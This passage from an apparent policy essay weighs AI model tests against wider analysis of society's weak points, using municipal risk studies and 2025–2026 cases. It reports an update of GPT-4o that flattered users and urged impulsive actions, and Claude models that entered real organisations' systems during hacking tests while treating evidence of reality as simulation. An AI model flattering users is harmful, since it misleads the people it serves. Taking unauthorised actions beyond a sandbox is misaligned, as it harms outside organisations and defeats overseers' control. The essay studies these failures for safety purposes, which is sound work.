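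*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applied the procedure to a published outline of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The outline covered an AI agent working inside the company that developed it. The analysis listed unsafe control actions and explored how some of them could arise. The paper found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and recommended using it alongside capability thresholds and model evaluations.

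This was an analysis on paper, so it doesn't show whether the company would have had fewer accidents. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. A hospital could use it to write a contract with the assistant's supplier or to plan a drill, but would need something else to decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

### What happened when the analyses became routine

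Sweden has long required public bodies to carry out risk and vulnerability analyses, so its experience shows what happens when such work becomes routine. Hassel studied eight municipalities. Most scored likelihood and consequences on a scale such as 1 to 4, much as in the hospital worksheet, then chose one event, or occasionally a few, to examine closely in a discussion exercise. Nearly all the participants worked for the municipality, often in the same department, and outside experts seldom took part. Many interviewees thought the process was more useful than the finished document was as a basis for decisions.

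The county-level analyses had a more basic weakness. Tehler, Brehmer and Jensen (2012), in *Designing societal safety*, read the 2010 analyses from all 21 county administrative boards to see how they justified their proposed measures. Four boards gave no context, five linked the measures to a type of danger, such as flooding, and twelve described a scenario in which the measure would be useful. None described what effect the measure would have. A reader might learn that a municipality should buy mobile flood barriers because a certain river could overflow, but not whether the barriers would keep the water out.

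The law did not explicitly require the boards to describe these effects, and Tehler and colleagues accept that many of the measures were probably useful. But a council can't choose between flood barriers and a generator without knowing what each would achieve. A company that reported its safeguards in the same way would list its classifiers without giving the share of attacks they stopped.

Lindbom (2020), in *Improving capability assessments for disaster risk management*, found that this problem is widespread outside Sweden. Of 36 publications describing ways to assess the capability to respond to disasters, 31 used indicators or indexes, which mostly record whether resources, plans and procedures exist. Such measures rate ten helicopters above five, whether or not the extra five would help put out a forest fire. The Australian trial's figure for software developers has the same weakness.

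Sweden's own method for assessing capability was a list of indicators and a rating scale, with no guidance on how to turn the indicators into a rating. Most of the officials Lindbom interviewed found it difficult to assess their capability this way, although the list helped them understand what the authorities wanted. When the requirement to assess capability ended in 2015, the assessments disappeared from the analyses, apparently because the officials had not found them useful enough to continue voluntarily.

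Lindbom also compared the risk analyses of 25 municipalities in southern Sweden with their emergency plans. In 24 cases the documents said the plan was based on the analysis, but it was unclear how one had influenced the other. In interviews, representatives of nine municipalities confirmed that the connection was weak. The municipalities mostly used standard plans, and sometimes wrote a specific one after an incident. An AI developer could easily treat a report on society's weak points the same way, citing it in a system card but making the release decision as before.

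Despite these failures, it may still be possible to describe capability well. Lindbom tested different descriptions of how a fictional municipality would respond to a forest fire or a flood. In two experiments, with 112 people from fire and rescue services and 107 municipal preparedness officers, participants found a general conclusion on its own the least useful for decisions. In a third, 20 people from fire services compared all the versions. They preferred the one that listed the resources and explained what the responders would do with them and how much that would reduce the damage. A one-word risk rating such as "moderate", which the EU's Code of Practice allows, resembles the format that participants found least useful.

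What people find useful may not lead them to better decisions, so Lindbom also had 49 officials play a computer game in which they ran a municipality and divided money between public services and emergency preparation. They found it harder to strike a good balance when the danger was a rare disaster than when it was a common accident, and an assessment of their capability helped. That is encouraging for AI, since the worst attacks would be rare too. But the game used exact figures for how much each investment would reduce the losses, which a real assessor would not have.

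Recent work in Norway suggests that a modest change of method can considerably alter the results of a risk assessment. For *Combining Event-Based and Functional Analysis in Municipal Risk Assessment*, Ibrahim (2026) helped the city of Oslo examine how 16 scenarios would affect 19 vital functions, such as health care and rescue services. Officials rated the strain on each function as low if the function could cope as usual, medium if it would have to reorganise, and high if it might stop or need outside help. Oslo's existing ranking, based on harm to life, nature and the economy, among other things, put an earthquake first. When the officials ranked the scenarios by strain on the city's functions, a cyberattack on electronic communications came first.

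Both rankings may be right, because an earthquake could kill more people while a cyberattack could disrupt more services. The work took 11 months and involved about 45 people. Ibrahim both studied the process and took part in it, and the ratings did not distinguish between larger and smaller versions of the same event. Even so, the exercise gave Oslo a reason to reconsider a danger that the earlier method had ranked lower, and nobody had to estimate how much a cyberattack would cost.

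### Ranking weaknesses and approving releases

Rough scores and indicators are good enough for a hospital deciding what to practise next month, or a government looking for gaps in its medical stockpiles. A mistake wastes a morning or leads to some unnecessary supplies, and the next review can correct it. STPA can also support decisions about procedures and contracts, and Hassel's network method can help a town decide which component needs a spare.

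Quantitative models can also help compare remedies, much as an official could compare the two towns without knowing the chance of an attack. In the example where AI raised the yearly damage to €18 million, if extra reservoirs would reduce the damage per successful attack by three-quarters and training staff would reduce the chance of success by a third, the reservoirs would prevent more damage however many attackers there were. This would be true even if the reservoirs reduced the damage per successful attack by only half.

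Approving a release is harder because the total has to be compared with a limit. If the limit on yearly damage is €20 million, the central estimate of €18 million is below it. But given the uncertainty described earlier, and assuming the errors are unrelated, there is about a 45% chance that the true figure is above the limit. The average of the simulated results is about €26 million because a few very high values pull it up. The model would pass on the central estimate and fail on the average, so the rule has to specify which one counts before anybody sees the results.

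Wide uncertainty doesn't always prevent a decision. If the limit were €200 million, the chance of exceeding it would be about 0.2%, and most regulators would probably be satisfied. But if the experts' errors all went in the same direction, that chance would rise to about 8%. The lawyers and officials writing such a rule would therefore need to know both how large the experts' errors are and how they are related. So far, the best check on that is to compare earlier forecasts with what happened.

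## Would a wider analysis have changed decisions? Cases from 2025 and 2026

This section covers five decisions by AI companies and governments that outsiders can examine. The questions for each are what people knew about the model, what they would have learned by studying its surroundings, and whether they would then have acted differently.

These five cases can't show how often a wider analysis matters, because they are public only because something went wrong or a company chose to publish. Nobody writes up an uneventful release that had no wider analysis. The companies also wrote many of the accounts themselves. Hindsight also makes the right question look obvious. In April 2025, an evaluator could have asked hundreds of questions about GPT-4o without knowing that the one about flattery was the one that mattered.

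### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

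OpenAI had tested the update with benchmarks for maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and with safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. Staff with long experience of the models had talked to the new version. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The benchmark results were generally good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experienced staff felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Nobody had tested for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

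An evaluator could have run such a test without studying society, by showing the model a series of bad business plans and counting how often it praised them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Someone who wants evaluations to cover only the model can therefore fairly say that OpenAI needed a better model test.

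The A/B test came closest to examining the model's surroundings, because it involved real people in ordinary use, but its result was misleading. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI had, in effect, already used the same preference to train the model, which had probably helped to cause the problem. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

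A small trial can also miss rare harms, as with the medical chatbots. If one user in a thousand asks for advice during a personal crisis, a trial with 20,000 users would include only about 20 such people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and one in a thousand of them would be 500,000 people.

OpenAI could have learned most from the model's surroundings by looking at what people used it for. It later wrote that people had started to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year before, and that this had not been a primary focus. Excessive praise could do far more damage when a user describes a plan to stop taking medication than when they share a poem. If the people choosing the tests had known how common requests for personal advice were, they might have made sycophancy a priority.

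OpenAI could have decided differently even without that knowledge. It considered holding the update back because the expert testers had doubts, but launched it because the trial users had responded well. OpenAI now calls this "the wrong call". It has promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results look good. The second promise would probably have been enough to stop the launch in April 2025, if staff had taken it seriously.

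The case also fits Leveson's account of accidents in which no part fails. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have made the model sycophantic when combined. But they were all changes to the model or the product, so OpenAI could have looked for the interaction without studying anything outside the company.

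### Tests connected to the real internet

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests include exercises in which a model has to break into a computer set up for the purpose and find a hidden piece of text. In some of them, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems.

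Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. These three occurred in or in connection with a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting records for METR, which is now investigating all four. A search of about 481 million records found no other incident as serious.

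Here the evaluators were wrong about the surroundings of their own test. A vulnerability analyst could have started from the disturbance "the model attacks everything it can reach", a reasonable assumption because the exercise told the model to attack something, and then asked what it could reach. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so a reliable check of the connection before each run should have prevented them.

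That check would have taken little effort, and it wouldn't have required Anthropic to cancel the tests or hold back a model. It is the clearest example here of how examining a model's surroundings could have prevented harm. Nearly everybody in the dispute would support it, since even people who want to test only the model need to know what they have connected it to.

The analyst would also have asked how soon anyone would notice an intrusion and how well those affected could respond. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. In the most serious incident, the operators of a public service took less than an hour to remove what the model had uploaded, but 15 systems had already installed it. It is unclear whether a better warning would have helped the owners of those systems, because they had very little time to respond.

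Both the connection and the models' behaviour contributed to the problem. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were biased towards that belief, disregarded good evidence against it, and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

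Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems, but it has since built one. In that exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every severely harmful run, the model considered at least part of the situation fake. Because the exercise was a simulation, Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

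A properly isolated test would therefore have protected the outside organisations, but Anthropic might have learned less about its model. If a model behaves recklessly in a simulation and its output describes the setting as simulated, an evaluator can't easily tell whether it would behave more carefully in a real one. The accident provided evidence on this question that no safe test had produced, but that doesn't justify leaving the connection open.

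Testers also cannot always isolate a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions there too, and the testers evidently did not foresee everything it would do with that access.

Better knowledge of the model alone might have changed one earlier decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits. Some of these rewarded the model for giving up when a task was impossible, for example. Anthropic chose the version trained without them. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests at the time, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises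 a mistake, and a version it later trained on a wider set of them showed less of the biased reasoning. The new exercise might have helped with this choice, but a study of hospitals or water companies would not have.

### A discovery about encryption

The surprise in November 2026 was that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, the methods of encrypting and signing data that are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic had used the models to work on these methods. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports the company's view that the attack posed no real-world risk to today's security.

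A capability test could show that the models had made the discovery, but not what it meant for a bank. Anthropic shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published two weeks later, sets out which standards the attack concerns, how much computing it would take to break them, and what their users should do.

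The main finding is about how the cost of the attack grows. The affected systems are built from mathematical structures called module lattices, which have k components of size n. Leaving out some smaller factors, the number of steps is

n^(p(k) · log n)

where p(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly with n than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Suppose for illustration that p(k) is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2. Doubling n from 256 to 512 then raises the cost from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps, whereas 2ⁿ would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Anyone who hoped to strengthen such a system by enlarging n would gain much less than they expected.

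But the two American standards built on these lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep n at 256 and become stronger by increasing k. The attack also needs vastly more computation than in the illustration. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer would be far too few to break the smallest versions with this attack. Older attacks need much less computation but are still far beyond practical reach.

The panel then advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods and to choose the highest security level that each application can support. It encouraged them to combine schemes based on different mathematics, and to design systems so that people can replace one scheme quickly if it fails. It also wanted standards bodies to approve more alternatives, even if they are less efficient. The panel took the attack as given and planned for what would follow, which is close to a vulnerability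 analysis, and making schemes replaceable would increase adaptive capacity.

This was only the beginning of such an analysis, because the panel did not examine which hospitals or payment systems would stop working if a standard failed, or how long each would need to replace it. Ryan (2026) went a little further in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, covering where the standards are used and what people who use them, or plan to, should do.

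The main decision did not change. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). The review could still have helped, because without it a frightened manager might have stopped the move until cryptographers agreed on what the discovery meant. According to the panel, this would have been the wrong response. The older systems that organisations would have kept using can be broken with far fewer quantum resources than the new attack needs. Nobody knows how many managers would have made this mistake, so the benefit of preventing it is hard to measure.

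In the same week, the US National Security Agency, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others urged a fast move to post-quantum methods, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026). The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) links the officials' urgency to separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, so the timing is not evidence that the lattice review sped up the move.

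One of the panel's requests was that AI companies start reporting which cryptographic systems their models had tried and failed to break, and how much effort they had spent on each. Developers could include this list in a system card without making any judgement about society, and the people who run the cryptographic systems could use it to decide what to replace first.

### Attacks on old weaknesses

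The NCSC said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were running automated hacking software, originally written to test defences, on cheap open models or on other models through illegally resold access.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen roughly eightfold since the spring, when the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the figures cover every reported breach of this kind, so they don't show how much of the rise AI caused.

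The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. It also judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026).

People who want to study a model's surroundings can cite that judgement. If the agency is right, whether a company lost its data depended mostly on its defences, and no test of a model could have predicted which companies would lose theirs. People who would concentrate on the model can reply that the same weaknesses existed in the spring, when there were far fewer breaches, and that what changed was the attackers' tools.

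Both can be right. Suppose that attackers made 4,000 attempts a month in the spring and 32,000 in the autumn, and that 5% of attempts succeeded in each season.

| | Breaches per month |
|---|---|
| Spring | 200 |
| Autumn | 1,600 |
| Autumn, if developers and police had halved the attempts | 800 |
| Autumn, if good practice had stopped 95% of the successful attacks | 80 |

The whole increase comes from more attempts, yet better defences would bring the total below its spring level. The remedy that would reduce attacks most can't be identified from the cause of the rise alone. Somebody also has to compare how much each remedy could achieve and how likely people are to adopt it.

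Both remedies were hard to put into practice in 2026. Developers couldn't recall the open models that attackers were running, and many organisations hadn't followed the good practice that would have stopped most of the attacks. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses, and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

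Another general report on weak defences would therefore probably not have changed much. Martin notes that the NCSC had repeatedly stressed the basics. A more specific forecast might have helped more. If a council had known that attempts were about to increase eightfold, it could have worked out that some repairs would now pay for themselves, as town B's council could when the chance of an attack doubled. But nobody has shown that councils or companies would have acted on such a forecast.

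The rise also exposes a weakness in some capability thresholds. A threshold based on whether a model lets attackers do something they couldn't do before may miss a model that lets them do what they already do faster, more cheaply and more often. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to alter attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. An evaluator could measure part of this change from the model alone, for instance by recording what each attempt costs, but how many attempts people then make depends on the attackers.

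A week after the November warning, a test of models did lead to new advice. Two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

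The new test was consistent with the agency's earlier statement, which described the tools used in actual attacks. The test covered the strongest models, whose abilities may take months to reach ordinary criminals. The warning came from a narrow evaluation, and the response dealt entirely with the surroundings. The warning is useful only if organisations can act on it before those abilities spread.

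### Waiting for safeguards or for repairs

A developer can give organisations more time by limiting who may use a new model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to large technology firms, a bank, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were meant to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

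Anthropic based the project on a judgement about the model's surroundings. It knew the model was good at finding flaws, but it also had to consider how many flaws existed, who could fix them and how long that might take. That judgement changed who got the model first and what they did with it, so this is the best example here of a wider analysis affecting a release.

Anthropic said that before releasing such a model to everybody, it needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It did not say that the Linux Foundation or the banks had to finish their repairs. The condition for release therefore concerned only the deployed system, although other people's readiness was part of the reason for the delay.

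Anthropic did measure that readiness. In the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it reported these figures for flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate of severity | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
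| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, or about 2% of the nearly 3,900 discovered flaws that Anthropic expected to prove real and serious. Anthropic said the figure was low partly because the usual 90-day repair period had not ended and it had probably missed some unannounced repairs. It also said that many maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down its reports.

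If Anthropic had promised to wait until maintainers had repaired 80% of the serious flaws, it would have had to choose between those two percentages, and finding more flaws could have moved it further from its target. A repair also protects nobody until users install it. Anthropic expected other developers to release similar models soon, and they might have done so while it waited.

Waiting could also slow down repairs, because a developer that withholds a model until defenders are ready also withholds it from most of the defenders. Anthropic reported that people had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was generally available, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Most of these repairs were companies fixing their own code, which is quicker than asking volunteers to fix theirs.

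In May, a rule about safeguards and a rule about repairs would have led to the same decision, because Anthropic thought no company yet had strong enough safeguards for such models, and most of the flaws were still open. The two rules could have led to different decisions later. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the new misuse classifiers that Anthropic added when it released Fable 5, which fits the condition Anthropic had set. A rule about repairs might still have delayed the release, depending on how many flaws were open by then, which the May figures can't show.

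The later restrictions also depended mainly on models and safeguards. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic had found that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

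How strict a standard for classifiers needs to be still depends on conditions outside the AI model. In a very simple model, harm is proportional to b × u, where b is the share of attempted attacks that get past the classifiers and u is the share of serious flaws that are still open. If u is 0.86, as it was for the reported flaws in May, and the classifiers miss 1% of attempts, the product is 0.0086. If maintainers reduced u to 0.2, the classifiers could miss 4.3% of attempts and the harm would be the same.

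Real attackers would concentrate on the flaws that remain open, so the relation wouldn't be this simple. But Anthropic needs some estimate of u to know how good its classifiers must be, and the maintainers need some estimate of b to know how urgently they must work.
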